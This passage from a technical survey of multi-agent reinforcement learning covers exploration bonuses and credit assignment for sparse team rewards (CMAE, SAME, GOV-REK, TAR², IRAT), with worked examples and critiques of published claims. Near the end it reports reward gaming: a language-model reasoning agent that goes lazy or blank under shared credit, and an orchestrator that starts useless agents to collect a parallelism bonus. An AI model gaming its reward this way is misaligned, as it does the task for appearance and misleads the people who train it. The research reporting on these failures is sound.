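The entropy is zero if the component never changes and at its maximum, ln n, if all n values are equally common. CMAE favours components whose entropy is far below the maximum. It picks one, searches a sample of past states for the state where that component has its rarest value, and makes that state a shared goal for all the agents. As training goes on, it also considers pairs of components, then triples.

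Sharing a goal keeps the agents from repeating one another's attempts. If two agents have five actions each and agree to try the least-used combination at every step, they try all 25 combinations in 25 steps, far fewer than if they choose at random.

The bonus for reaching a goal affects only a set of exploration policies. The policies the agents finally use learn from the task reward alone, which protects them from bias much as MATE does.

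Liu and colleagues compared CMAE with ordinary Q-learning on three tasks, running each test five times. In Push-Box, two agents must push a box to the wall of a 15 by 15 grid, and the box moves only when both push in the same direction. In Pass, one agent must stand on a switch to open a door for the other, and both must end up in the far room. Secret Room has three such doors, only one of which leads to the reward. CMAE solved all three tasks in every run within 3 million steps, while Q-learning never solved any of them, even with a bonus for reaching new states.

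In StarCraft, CMAE outperformed the other methods, but its results varied widely between runs. With three marines on each side and sparse reward, it won 47.7% of battles, with a standard deviation of 35.1 points across runs, while the best other method won 11.7%. CMAE's win rate fell to 9.4% when it searched the full state directly, so most of the gain came from searching small parts of the state. No method won any battles with three stalkers against five zealots, where the stalkers have to scatter the enemies and kill them one by one.

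### SAME: a bonus for rare values

SAME turns the assumption into a bonus, so it needs neither goals nor separate exploration policies. Xu and colleagues start from the entropy of every part of the state, where a part can be one component, a pair, or any larger combination. Raising the sum of these entropies would make the agents cover every part evenly. But most parts have nothing to do with the reward, so Xu and colleagues want some to count for more. They assume that the parts the agents have explored least are the likeliest to matter, and define the uncertainty of a part as

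U = ln n / H

where n is the number of values it can take. U equals 1 when coverage is perfectly even and grows as coverage becomes more uneven. The agents then try to increase

J = Σ ln(1 + 1/U)

summed over all parts. Even coverage still gives the highest J, but a gain in entropy raises J more in a poorly explored part than in an equally large part that the agents already know well.

A state with 100 components has 2¹⁰⁰ parts, which is too many to sum over, so SAME keeps only the terms for single components. No term is negative, so this shorter sum can't exceed J, and the agents are raising a lower bound on J. On the 10 by 10 grid, the state has six coordinates with ten values each, so the program tracks only 60 frequencies, even though there are a million joint states.

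Each component contributes to the bonus for a new state as follows:

b = [1 / ((1 + 1/U) ln n)] × (−ln p − 1)

The first factor is a weight that increases with the component's uncertainty. The second measures how rare the component's new value is, where p is the share of visited states in which that value has occurred. Suppose an agent has spent equal time in all ten columns, while the box has spent 91% of the time in its starting column and 1% in each of the others.

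| | Agent enters another column | Box enters a rare column |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy H | 2.30 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty U | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Weight | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Rarity term | 1.30 | 3.61 |
| Contribution b | 0.28 | 1.29 |

Moving the box contributes about 4.5 times as much as moving the agent. Most of this difference comes from the rarity term. For components with the same number of values, the weight can at most double. The weight varies more between components with different numbers of values, and it favours those with few, such as a door that is either open or closed. The rarity term is negative for any value that occurs more than about 37% of the time, so common values can reduce the bonus. For example, pushing the box back to its starting column contributes −0.32.

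The full bonus combines these contributions with a count of visits to the whole state:

B = (m / √N) × (1 + β Σ m_e b_e)

N is the number of visits to the new state so far, and β is a constant. The factor m is 1 on the first visit in an episode and 0 on later ones, so the agents can't earn the bonus repeatedly by cycling through the same states, as they could with the handoff bonus. The factor m_e is 1 if component e has just changed and 0 otherwise. The agents add B, multiplied by another constant, to the task reward. All of them receive the same bonus, so they still share one reward.

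The bonus B isn't a difference of potentials, so the invariance theorem doesn't cover it. Xu and colleagues rely instead on the count N, which shrinks the bonus towards zero as the agents revisit a state, so the bonus can still distort behaviour early in training. In StarCraft and football, where the state is continuous, they divide each of its components into intervals and replace the visit count with a neural network's estimate of how unfamiliar a state is. They also drop the factor m there, so nothing rules out repeated visits within an episode.

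### When reward needs two conditions at once

Looking only at single components works well if one component decides the reward, as when the box has to reach the left-hand wall. But suppose the reward needs two switches to be on together, and the agents have had each switch on half the time but never both. Each switch alone already has maximum entropy, so the agents can't raise the single-component sum further, even though the pair has only half its maximum entropy. The full objective J would reflect that gap, but the lower bound doesn't.

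The visit count N favours the missing combination because the agents have never visited it. But it favours every other unvisited state just as much, and the grid may have hundreds of thousands of those. Besides assuming that reward depends on few components, SAME therefore assumes that agents will find the reward by varying those components one at a time, with some help from the count.

Despite this gap, SAME solved small tasks with joint conditions, such as Pass, where both agents have to reach the far room. CMAE can search pairs and triples of components directly, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and Liu and colleagues searched only combinations of fewer than four. A newer method, from *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, rewards each agent according to how much its own observation affects the likelihood of the team's joint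 observation. This directs the search towards states that need coordination, and the agents learned faster in continuous tasks with sparse reward.

### How SAME performed

Xu and colleagues ran every experiment with five random seeds. On grid tasks such as Push-Box and Pass, the other methods that reached a 40% success rate needed 1.1 to 2.9 times as many samples as SAME to get there. Only SAME solved a larger version of Pass. CMAE could solve the easier grid tasks but was unstable, and it failed on the harder ones.

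The StarCraft tests gave a reward of 1 when all the enemies were dead and nothing before that. Neither QMIX, a standard method for training teams on a shared reward, nor CDS, which encourages agents to behave differently from each other, ever learned to win. Two methods with bonuses for unfamiliar situations could win small battles but needed between 2.1 and 10.6 times as many samples as SAME. SAME also learned to win with 27 marines against 30, and with three stalkers against five zealots, where CMAE had scored zero. Xu and colleagues took CMAE's StarCraft results from the original paper, so the two methods were not tested under identical conditions.

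In simulated football, where only goals earned a reward, SAME did slightly better than CDS on the easiest of three attacking drills and clearly better on the two harder ones.

Removing either the single-component part of the bonus or the uncertainty weight made performance much worse. The bonus also tended to favour sensible components. In Secret Room it put most weight on the doors and the agents' horizontal positions, and in a battle of five marines against six it favoured health and weapon cooldown.

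The assumption about uncertainty could still mislead the agents. If the grid also contained a heavy rock unrelated to the reward, its position would be as hard to change as the box's, and SAME would encourage the agents to push it too. The method also needs the global state during training, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

*MESA* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) learns where reward lies from earlier tasks. It first identifies which joint states and actions led to high reward in a set of training tasks, then trains several exploration policies to cover that region in new tasks. The method relies on evidence rather than a guess about uncertainty, but it requires training tasks that resemble the new one.

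### GOV-REK: searching for a useful reward surface

Rana, Oesterle and Brinkmann (2024), in *GOV-REK*, assume a shape for the reward. They add an extra reward across the map that is similar in neighbouring places. They build it from simple functions that they call governance kernels. A squared-exponential kernel, for example, forms a hill. With a height and width of 1, it gives 1 at the centre, 0.61 one cell away and 0.14 two cells away. Other kernels form slopes or waves, and a designer can add several together. An agent can have its own kernel, based on where it starts, or share one with the others. In games without a map, the kernels cover the table of joint actions.

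A search procedure modelled on Hyperband, a method for tuning the settings of learning programs, chooses among the landscapes. If the longest training run takes 27 units of time, the search trains 27 landscapes for one unit each, then the best nine for three units, the best three for nine, and the best one for 27. A landscape that helps only late in training could be eliminated in the first round, so Hyperband also runs series that start with fewer candidates and longer training. Rana and colleagues repeat the whole search several times, altering and combining some of the winners between searches.

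The main test is a delivery task in which two agents must cooperate to bring a package to its destination. The only reward is 2.5 for delivery. A single joint policy controls both agents, so the test can't show whether separate learners would coordinate.

On a 5 by 5 grid, Rana and colleagues compared GOV-REK with hand-designed rewards for picking up the package, exchanging it and getting closer to the goal. They averaged five runs of 120,000 steps. The agents learned faster with GOV-REK, especially from random starting positions, and finished their deliveries in fewer steps. With the hand-designed rewards, they collected more reward despite delivering more slowly, which suggests they were repeating rewarded subtasks. GOV-REK also worked with obstacles on the map, though the agents then took longer routes.

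Learning was harder on larger maps. By the formula Rana and colleagues use, a 5 by 5 grid has 70 direct routes from corner to corner, and a 10 by 10 grid has 48,620. The plain kernels kept the agents searching near the places with high extra reward. Rana and colleagues therefore added decay, which lowers a place's extra reward each time an agent visits it, and learning improved.

### Does normalisation preserve the equilibria?

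Rana and colleagues say that GOV-REK satisfies the conditions of potential-based shaping because they normalise the kernels, dividing each value by the kernel's total and by the number of agents. With two agents, the extra rewards on each agent's map then add up to 0.5.

This makes the bonus smaller but doesn't turn it into a difference of potentials. Suppose two neighbouring cells each have an extra reward of 0.05. An agent that steps back and forth between them gets 0.05 at every step. If γ = 0.99 and the episode never ends, the discounted total is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, twice the reward for delivery. Under potential-based shaping, the step back would cancel the gain, as it does in the handoff loop.

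With γ = 0.9, the same loop is worth only 0.5 and would do no harm, so whether a normalised kernel is safe depends on the rest of the task. Decay is a better safeguard than normalisation. If each visit halves a cell's extra reward, the two cells can never yield more than 0.2 in total. However, adding a decaying reward still isn't potential-based shaping.

The experiments also give some reason to doubt the claim. When Rana and colleagues used the learning algorithm A2C instead of PPO, the agents learned to exchange the package but never delivered it, even on a small map.

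### Did the kernels increase cooperation?

The second test is a social dilemma in which 16 agents learn separate policies. The game has no states, so a kernel's extra reward depends on the joint action. In one version, partial cooperation earns a partial reward. In the other, the agents get the cooperation reward only if all 16 cooperate. If each agent cooperated at random half the time, all 16 would cooperate once in 65,536 attempts on average. This second version is a true social dilemma only if an agent gains by defecting when the other 15 cooperate. Otherwise, it is closer to a Stag Hunt.

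The claim about potential-based shaping fails here. As in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a potential would change every payoff by the same amount, so it couldn't make cooperation more attractive. A kernel that does make it more attractive has changed the game's payoffs, and possibly its equilibria.

Rana and colleagues report that agents with kernels earned more on average than agents without them, but these returns include the reward from the kernels themselves. Rana and colleagues attribute the gain to this extra reward when all the agents had equal payoffs. When payoffs differed between agents, the gain was larger, and they take this as evidence that the kernels worked better in the harder setting. They may be right, but the larger gain could also come from the kernels' reward. Only the task return, reported separately, could show whether the agents cooperated more.

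The same problem affects the search, which selects kernels partly by the total reward agents collect. A kernel can score well by adding more reward, although normalisation limits the amount and the search also selects for short episodes. In the delivery task, the shorter episodes are better evidence than total reward, because extra reward alone can't shorten a delivery.

### Building in knowledge about actions

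Designers sometimes know more about what agents should do than about where the reward is. The Cooperation Graph, which Fu and colleagues used to defend landmarks against invaders, relies on this kind of knowledge. It assigns each agent to a cluster and each cluster to a ready-made group action. The learner only decides which agent to move between clusters and which cluster to give a new group action.

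Using clusters and group actions reduces the number of choices. Fifteen agents with five actions each would have about 30 billion joint actions. With six clusters and 12 group actions, the learner has 6² × 12² = 5,184 options at each decision. Fu and colleagues hope this will reduce second-order sparsity, the problem of dividing a team reward among agents, to the first-order problem of a late reward.

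In a second task, 50 agents had to carry four heavy loads to different places. They got small rewards when a load started moving or arrived, and a larger one if all four arrived in time. The success rate was 96.6% with six clusters but 26.8% with four, because four clusters couldn't run enough operations at once. Fu and colleagues report no results for rival algorithms on either task, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the graph and how much from the group actions. Someone also has to write new group actions for every task.

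Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use preferences over individual actions. Their method, LIGHT, subtracts the distance between an agent's action preferences and those of a rule from the reward. Under one StarCraft rule, an agent should move if its health is below 15 or it can't attack. Suppose the rule gives moving a probability of 0.9 and attacking 0.1, while the agent gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Ignoring a learned transformation that LIGHT applies first, the distance is √(0.7² + 0.7²) ≈ 0.99, so LIGHT subtracts 0.99 from the reward. It subtracts nothing if the preferences match exactly.

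Wu and colleagues call these rules human knowledge, but they extracted them from recorded multi-agent data with decision trees, a method for finding simple if-then rules. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well LIGHT would work with advice from people.

With five seeds per test, LIGHT outperformed five other methods on four StarCraft maps with sparse reward and on two food-collecting tasks. In a battle of four against four, its agents acted in line with the rules 85% of the time, compared with 71% for QMIX. Performance fell when Wu and colleagues replaced the rules with random preferences, so the content of the rules mattered. However, nothing in the formula makes the penalty fade, so the rule would still penalise a wounded agent for firing one last shot that could win the battle.

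### Rewarding influence

An alternative is to look for places where agents affect one another, without assuming which components determine the reward. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposed two such methods, EITI and EDTI, which also give each agent a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states.

EITI rewards agent 1 for changing what happens to agent 2:

β ln [ p(agent 2's next state, given both agents' states and actions) / p(agent 2's next state, given only its own) ]

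Suppose agent 2 gets through a door in 5% of its attempts overall, but always succeeds when agent 1 is standing on the switch. If agent 2 goes through while agent 1 is on the switch, agent 1 gets a reward of β ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3β. If agent 1's position makes no difference to agent 2's chance of success, the reward is β ln 1 = 0.

EDTI also accounts for the value of the influence. It replaces the logarithm with 1 − 0.05/1 = 0.95, multiplied by the discounted value that agent 2 can expect after passing the door, and adds agent 2's own curiosity bonus. Once the agents' curiosity about an empty room has worn off, opening its door earns almost nothing.

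This difference appeared in Secret Room, where only one of three doors led to the reward. After 7,400 rounds of updates, EITI still rewarded agents equally for all three doors, while EDTI singled out the useful one and performed better. In Pass, where the only door mattered, EITI learned faster. Both methods also solved Push-Box, where the box moves only if both agents push, while the competing methods earned little or no reward. Each experiment used five seeds.

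Later tests of EITI and EDTI were less favourable. Liu and colleagues ran the original code on the sparse versions of Pass, Secret Room and Push-Box, and neither method solved any of them within 3 million environment steps. Xu and colleagues also found that both methods failed. But *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* reports that EITI succeeded in 46% of Secret Room episodes and EDTI in 34% after 20,000 updates, averaged over ten runs. The paper's own method reached 68%. In the original tests, EDTI had done better than EITI.

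The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues counted updates to the policy, and a single update can use many environment steps. Liu and colleagues criticise this measure because it doesn't show how much data a method needs. EITI and EDTI may well solve these tasks with enough data, but they must first learn to predict how the agents affect one another. CMAE and SAME don't need to learn this on the grid tasks because they only count states.

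Rewarding agents for influencing one another also assumes something about where reward lies, though the assumption is weaker. It helps if the reward lies behind a door that one agent must hold open for another, but less if the agents should spread out and search separately.

*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) covers that case with bonuses that depend on how new a place is to every agent. For example, a place might have a novelty of 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.1 for its partner.

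- An independent bonus gives agent 1 the full 0.9.
- A minimum bonus gives it 0.1, because the partner already knows the place. This discourages agents from searching the same area twice.
- A covering bonus rewards agent 1 because the place is newer to it than to the average agent.
- A burrowing bonus gives it nothing here and rewards only places that it knows better than average, so each agent keeps searching its own area to the end.

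The best bonus depends on the task. Agents looking for missing people should split up, but agents in dangerous territory may do better together. Iqbal and Sha therefore train a policy for each bonus and let a controller choose among them, much as in MATE. In a grid world and a 3D shooting game, this method matched or beat the best single bonus without needing more samples.

### Later comparisons

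The results for SAME date from 2023, and two later comparisons included neither SAME nor CMAE. *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* (2024) tested eight methods on StarCraft with sparse reward, and Wu and colleagues compared LIGHT with five others in 2025. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the state of the art in exploration somewhat unclear, because methods often do well in some domains and less well in others. It also questions whether CMAE can handle large problems, and says that building its combinations of components requires knowledge of the task. Liu and colleagues say that CMAE selects components without such knowledge. Both claims can be right, because someone has to describe the state in meaningful components before CMAE selects among them.

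Some newer methods aim to use less of this knowledge. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (2025), the agents get a reward of 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The designer specifies the goal but, unlike with an earlier method called LAIES, doesn't have to list which parts of the environment matter.

*Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) examines which parts of the state each agent's actions can affect, such as a particular enemy's health. On one StarCraft map, its method did 56% better than the strongest rival after 1.6 million steps. Two older methods, MASER and FoX, had worked well in their original tests but did poorly here because the reward was sparser.

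The word "sparse" covers quite different rewards in these StarCraft tests:

| Work | Reward in the sparse setting |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1 when all enemies are dead |
| *Imagine, Initialize, and Explore* | A reward when one enemy dies and when all are dead |
| *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* | 1 or −1 at the end of the battle |
| Wu and colleagues | 200 for a win, 10 for each enemy killed, −5 for each ally lost |

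The difference affects the results. QMIX did fairly well in Wu and colleagues' tests, where each kill earned a reward, but never learned to win in Xu and colleagues' tests, even on two maps that both groups used. We therefore can't infer from LIGHT's advantage over QMIX how LIGHT would compare with SAME when only victory earns a reward.

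## How can a late team reward be divided among agents and moments?

When a team is rewarded only for winning a battle, it has to work out which units' actions led to the win and when those actions occurred. A designer can split the team's reward, or give each agent its own reward and limit how far that reward can lead the agent away from the team's goal.

### Why one shared reward produces lazy agents

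Suppose three robots have 100 steps to bring a heavy box to an exit. Two robots can carry it. The team gets a reward of 1 if the box arrives and 0 otherwise. Many learning methods compare this result with the team's recent average and make every action in the episode more likely if the result was better. If the box arrives half the time, a success counts as 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and a failure as −0.5.

After a success, all 300 actions get the same push of 0.5, including the third robot's waiting and the two carriers' wandering before they found the box. Over many episodes these pushes average out, because waiting comes before failures as often as before successes, but the third robot then learns nothing about whether to help.

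The robot can also learn that helping is bad. Suppose a third carrier would raise the success rate from 50% to 80% once it was skilled, but at first it gets in the way and lowers the rate to 40%. Each early attempt to help counts as 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so the robot learns to wait before it becomes skilled at carrying. This is one way a lazy agent can emerge.

In *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2024) treat the same problem as one of noise. They write each agent's learning signal as its own contribution plus its teammates' contributions, which are noise to that agent. If ten agents' contributions vary independently and equally, 90% of the variance in each agent's signal comes from the other nine.

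### Difference rewards

A difference reward pays an agent for what the team would have lost without it. If G is the team's score for the agents' joint action, agent i receives

D_i = G(what everyone did) − G(the same, with agent i's action replaced by a default)

In the box example, suppose the default action is to wait. If robots 1 and 2 carry the box while robot 3 waits, the team scores 1. If robot 1 had waited instead, robot 2 would have been the only carrier and the team would have scored 0, so robot 1 gets 1 − 0 = 1. Robot 2 gets 1 for the same reason. Robot 3 was already waiting, so switching it to the default changes nothing and it gets 1 − 1 = 0.

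| Robots carrying | Team score | Each carrier receives | Each idle robot receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | – |

The difference rewards need not add up to the team's score. They total 2 with two carriers and 0 with three, because the team could have spared any one of the three.

In a one-step game like this, difference rewards leave the equilibria unchanged. The subtracted score doesn't depend on agent i's action, so changing that action changes D_i and G by the same amount. This argument may not hold in a longer task. If the designer applies the default one step at a time, the subtracted score depends on the current state, which agent i's earlier actions helped produce.

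Difference rewards also require knowing what the score would have been without the agent's action. With a late reward, that means simulating the rest of the episode or training a model to predict the result. Difference rewards also don't make the first success easier to find. A robot that tries to carry the box alone gets 0, just as it would from the team reward.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, avoids the odd totals by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team. Two carriers get 1/2 each and the idle robot gets 0, while three carriers get 1/3 each. But the exact calculation involves every subset of the team, and 20 agents have about a million subsets, so learning methods only approximate it.

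COMA (2018) makes a similar comparison without changing the reward. It holds the teammates' actions fixed, estimates how much better an agent's action was than its usual behaviour, and uses that estimate in the learning update.

### Adding potentials

A difference reward distinguishes each agent's contribution but arrives as late as the team reward. A potential-based reward can arrive earlier, but if the potential depends on the state of the box, it gives every agent the same reward. In 2014, Devlin, Yliniemi, Kudenko and Tumer combined the two. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the combination can speed up learning without changing the Nash equilibria.

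Suppose the potential is 0.5 when the box is off the ground and 0 in every other state, and γ = 0.9. When robots 1 and 2 lift the box, all three robots get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the box arrives one step later, each robot loses 0.5, or 0.45 after discounting. The early reward therefore cancels out for all three robots, leaving only the difference reward of 1 that the carriers get on arrival.

The counterfactual can also serve as the potential. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) builds an agent's potential from the reward the other agents would collect if that agent disappeared from a given moment on. The agents still learn from the team reward, and the counterfactual is used only as a potential, so it cancels over an episode if the conditions of the invariance theorem hold.

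### How TAR² splits the reward

Other methods learn the split from data. *Agent-Time Attention for Sparse Rewards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by She, Gupta and Kochenderfer, trains a neural network to redistribute a late reward across both agents and time. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues introduced Temporal-Agent Reward Redistribution (TAR²) in 2024, and Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues developed it further in *TAR²* (2025). It takes the same approach, with the added claim that its split preserves the best policies.

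The network takes a finished episode as input, including every agent's observations and actions and how the episode ended, and predicts a reward for each agent at each step. Training reduces the squared difference between the sum of these predictions and the episode's true return. The network also learns to predict each agent's actions, which helps it represent what those actions did.

To use the predictions, TAR² turns them into positive weights. The weights for the time steps add up to 1, and so do the weights for the agents at each step. An agent's reward at a step is

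agent weight × time weight × the episode's return

For a successful delivery with a return of 1, the split might look like this:

| Stage | Time weight | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the box | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Lifting it | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Carrying it out | 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The nine rewards add up to 1, but a network that gave the whole reward to robot 3 would fit this episode equally well, because the training error depends only on the total. The network has to learn the split by comparing episodes, for instance by finding that boxes arrive just as often when robot 3 waits. Even then, the sum is an approximation. When a box needs two carriers, there is no natural way to split the reward between them, because either one alone would have earned nothing.

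### Does the split preserve the best policies?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that TAR² is a form of potential-based shaping. They define an agent's potential as the total reward the agent has received so far from the split. The agent's reward at each step is then the change in its potential, which is the form potential-based shaping takes when γ = 1, as their proof assumes.

The invariance theorem also requires the potential to depend only on the state, or on the state and the time. The potential in TAR² depends on the return of the whole episode, so the same state, with the box just off the ground, has a high potential if the robots later deliver the box and zero potential if they drop it.

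The theorem also requires the rewards to cancel over an episode, but these rewards do not. The usual fix, setting the final potential to zero, would cancel everything the agent had received. Without that fix, the agent keeps its share of the team's return, and that share can depend on its actions.

Suppose a football player can either pass to a better-placed teammate, which leads to a goal 90% of the time, or shoot, which succeeds 70% of the time. The network gives the player 20% of the credit for a goal after a pass and 80% after its own shot. In the formal version of TAR², the player receives the team reward plus its share.

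| | Pass | Shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Player's share | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Team reward plus share | 1.08 | 1.26 |

The team does better if the player passes, but the player gets more reward by shooting. Splitting the reward has given the player a reason to act against the team, even though the game is fully cooperative.

The second claim about TAR² is that it changes only the size of a learning update, never its direction. The same example contradicts this, because the team reward pushes the player towards passing while the split reward pushes it towards shooting. The proof derives a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that varies between episodes, but then treats it as constant.

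Both claims hold if γ = 1 and each agent's total share never varies, as when every agent always gets an equal part. But then an agent's share doesn't depend on whether it carried or idled. If γ is below 1, the timing of the reward also matters. A reward of 1 after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at γ = 0.99, so an agent can gain by favouring behaviour that the network rewards early.

In the introduction to their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues made the narrower claim that a class of potential-based redistribution functions exists. That can be true even if a trained network does not produce one of these functions.

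### How TAR² performed

The method may still work well in practice, since a network's errors need not tempt the agents into worse play. Kapoor and colleagues tested it on three football drills and three battles in SMACLite, a lightweight version of the StarCraft tests. They compared it with four other ways of spreading the reward, all using the same learning algorithm:

- an equal split over all steps and agents
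- AREL, which spreads the reward over time
- a version of AREL that also divides it among agents
- STAS, which uses approximate Shapley values

TAR² reached higher returns than all four on all six tasks. The equal split stopped improving early, and the AREL versions sometimes collapsed in football. On the football drills, TAR² also matched or beat agents that received the ordinary reward at every step.

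Removing any one of three parts made the results worse. Learning was slower and varied more without action prediction, and it became unstable without the weights that add up to 1. Performance fell significantly without information about how the episode ended.

These tests delayed the reward without making it rare. Kapoor and colleagues added up the environment's frequent rewards during each episode and gave the total at the end, so agents that lost a battle could still receive some reward for the damage they did. If agents were rewarded only for winning, every early episode would return 0 and TAR² would have nothing to divide. Kapoor and colleagues also reported reward per agent instead of win rates, which makes the results hard to compare with other StarCraft tests.

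For comparison, Kapoor and colleagues also included agents that each received a reward at the end for their own contribution. They warn that this can make agents greedy and discourage teamwork. A learned split creates the same risk if it closely follows individual contributions.

### IRAT: one policy for each kind of reward

Designers often have useful individual rewards but don't trust them. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for this problem called IRAT. Each agent learns an individual policy from its own frequent rewards and a team policy from the rare team reward. During training, the individual policy chooses the actions, and the team policy learns from the resulting episodes, with a correction because a different policy produced them. After training, the agent uses only the team policy.

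IRAT links the two policies by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when both give every action the same probability and grows as they differ. Early in training, the penalty mainly pulls the team policy towards the individual one, so the team policy picks up basic skills. This pull weakens over time, while another draws the individual policy towards the team policy. The agent then explores the areas where the team reward lies.

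IRAT also limits single updates that would move the individual and team policies further apart. Suppose the individual policy shoots with probability 0.6 and the team policy with probability 0.3, a ratio of 2. IRAT takes the smaller of two possible steps if the individual reward favours even more shooting, and the larger if it favours less.

### When individual rewards mislead

Wang and colleagues tested IRAT with individual rewards of different quality. In one task, five slow predators chased two faster prey. Each predator got 5 for hitting a prey and a penalty for being far from one, but the team got its reward of 20 only when more than one predator hit the same prey. The individual reward was useful here, even though it didn't depend on cooperation. IRAT did best, agents trained on the individual reward alone did fairly well, and those trained on the team reward alone learned almost nothing.

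In one search task, four agents had to find two landmarks, and at least two agents had to reach a landmark together to discover it. Each agent received a penalty equal to its distance from the nearest undiscovered landmark. This reward was misleading because discovering a landmark could increase an agent's penalty. For an agent 0.1 away from one landmark and 2 away from the other, the penalty jumped from 0.1 to 2 per step once the team discovered the nearer one. Agents learned to avoid this jump by stopping where they were. IRAT did better than the other methods that learned anything, which found only one landmark, for a team reward of 10 per episode.

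In another task, the individual and team rewards directly conflicted. Three agents had to reach a target at the same moment, but each also had an individual incentive not to collide. The agents (size 0.1) were larger than the target (size 0.02), so they could not succeed without colliding. Agents trained on individual rewards alone approached the target at first, then succeeded less often as they learned to keep apart. Wang and colleagues report that IRAT earned a much higher team reward than any other method, but a lower individual reward than the agents trained on individual rewards alone.

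All these rewards, even the bad ones, brought the agents near the team's goal at some point. IRAT depends on this because the team policy learns from episodes that the individual policy produces. If an individual reward kept agents away from the target from the start, the team policy would have few successes to learn from.

The largest test was five-a-side football in one half of the pitch. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and individual rewards covered positioning, passing, shooting and keeping the ball. IRAT averaged 6 goals per game within 5 million training steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Agents trained only on individual rewards improved until about 15 million steps, then scored fewer goals as they found better ways to collect those rewards. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards kept improving but did not reach IRAT's level.

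Agents that learned from goals alone caught up near the end of the 50 million steps, so in this test IRAT mainly saved training time. It also produced little visible teamwork. None of the methods learned to rely on passes, despite the rewards for passing. The players dribbled into the penalty area and shot, which was enough to beat the built-in opponent.

### Language models that leave the work to each other

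Lazy agents have also appeared among language models trained together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied ReMA, a system in which two agents take turns solving mathematics problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and checks progress, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and training gives every turn the same credit.

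Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by blocking the model's attention to that agent's message and checking how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had a substantial influence before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent had far less than the meta-thinking agent. The reasoning agent often copied or summarised the plan, and sometimes left its message blank.

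The system solved 75.0% of the 500 problems in MATH500 before training and 74.4% after it. Instructions against trivial answers raised accuracy to 75.6% and narrowed the gap in influence without closing it. These differences are three to six problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence that laziness did harm. The change in influence is clearer evidence that one agent had stopped contributing.

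Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the learning signal by the number of turns. Each turn counts for 1/2 in a correct two-turn solution and 1/6 in a correct six-turn solution, so, other things equal, training reinforces a turn in the shorter solution three times as strongly. This favored conversations with a lazy agent, which were shorter early in training.

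Under their formula, a turn in a short conversation that ends in a wrong answer gets three times the penalty of a turn in a long one. This contradicts their claim that training penalises short failures less and so favours them too. The formula therefore explains laziness best where lazy conversations still reach the right answer, as can happen when the planner solves the problem alone.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence. It compares the probability of the next message with and without the current one. If a message raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the difference in natural logarithms is about 1.6. If the message only repeats earlier content, the difference is close to 0. The method averages over similar messages from other attempts to get a steadier estimate. The influence reward resembles a difference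 reward whose default is silence, except that it measures the effect on the next message instead of the score.

A wrong message can also have a large influence, so the method combines the influence reward with the reward for the final answer. It also trains the reasoning agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that work has misled it. Zhang and colleagues report that the complete method reduces laziness and improves performance on difficult problems. Since the influence reward isn't potential-based, it isn't guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged.

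The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists the lazy agent as a known failure of language-model teams that share a reward. One remedy it describes for a related training problem is to normalise the learning signal separately for each agent.

The survey also describes a problem with rewarding teamwork in systems where one model, the orchestrator, starts other agents and hands them parts of a task. If the orchestrator gets a bonus for running agents in parallel, it can start agents that do no useful work. Training for the language model Kimi K2.5 used extra rewards of this general kind but gradually reduced them to zero, so that the task's outcome remained the main objective. Two other systems, MATPO and Agent Lightning, make the reward for using a tool depend on whether the whole task succeeds, not only on whether the tool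 ran correctly.

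## Can extra rewards be learned from experience or written by a language model?

TAR² learns how to divide a reward the team has already earned. Other methods produce a new reward, either by training a neural network on the agents' experience or by having a language model write or judge it. This saves the designer work but makes it harder to predict what the reward will encourage.

### Learning a reward from a ranking

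Suppose a robot earns 3 points in one stretch of an episode and 1 point in another, but receives each total only at the end of the stretch. A program can tell from the totals which stretch went better, but not which steps earned the points. With enough such comparisons, it can work out which actions tend to occur in the better stretches.

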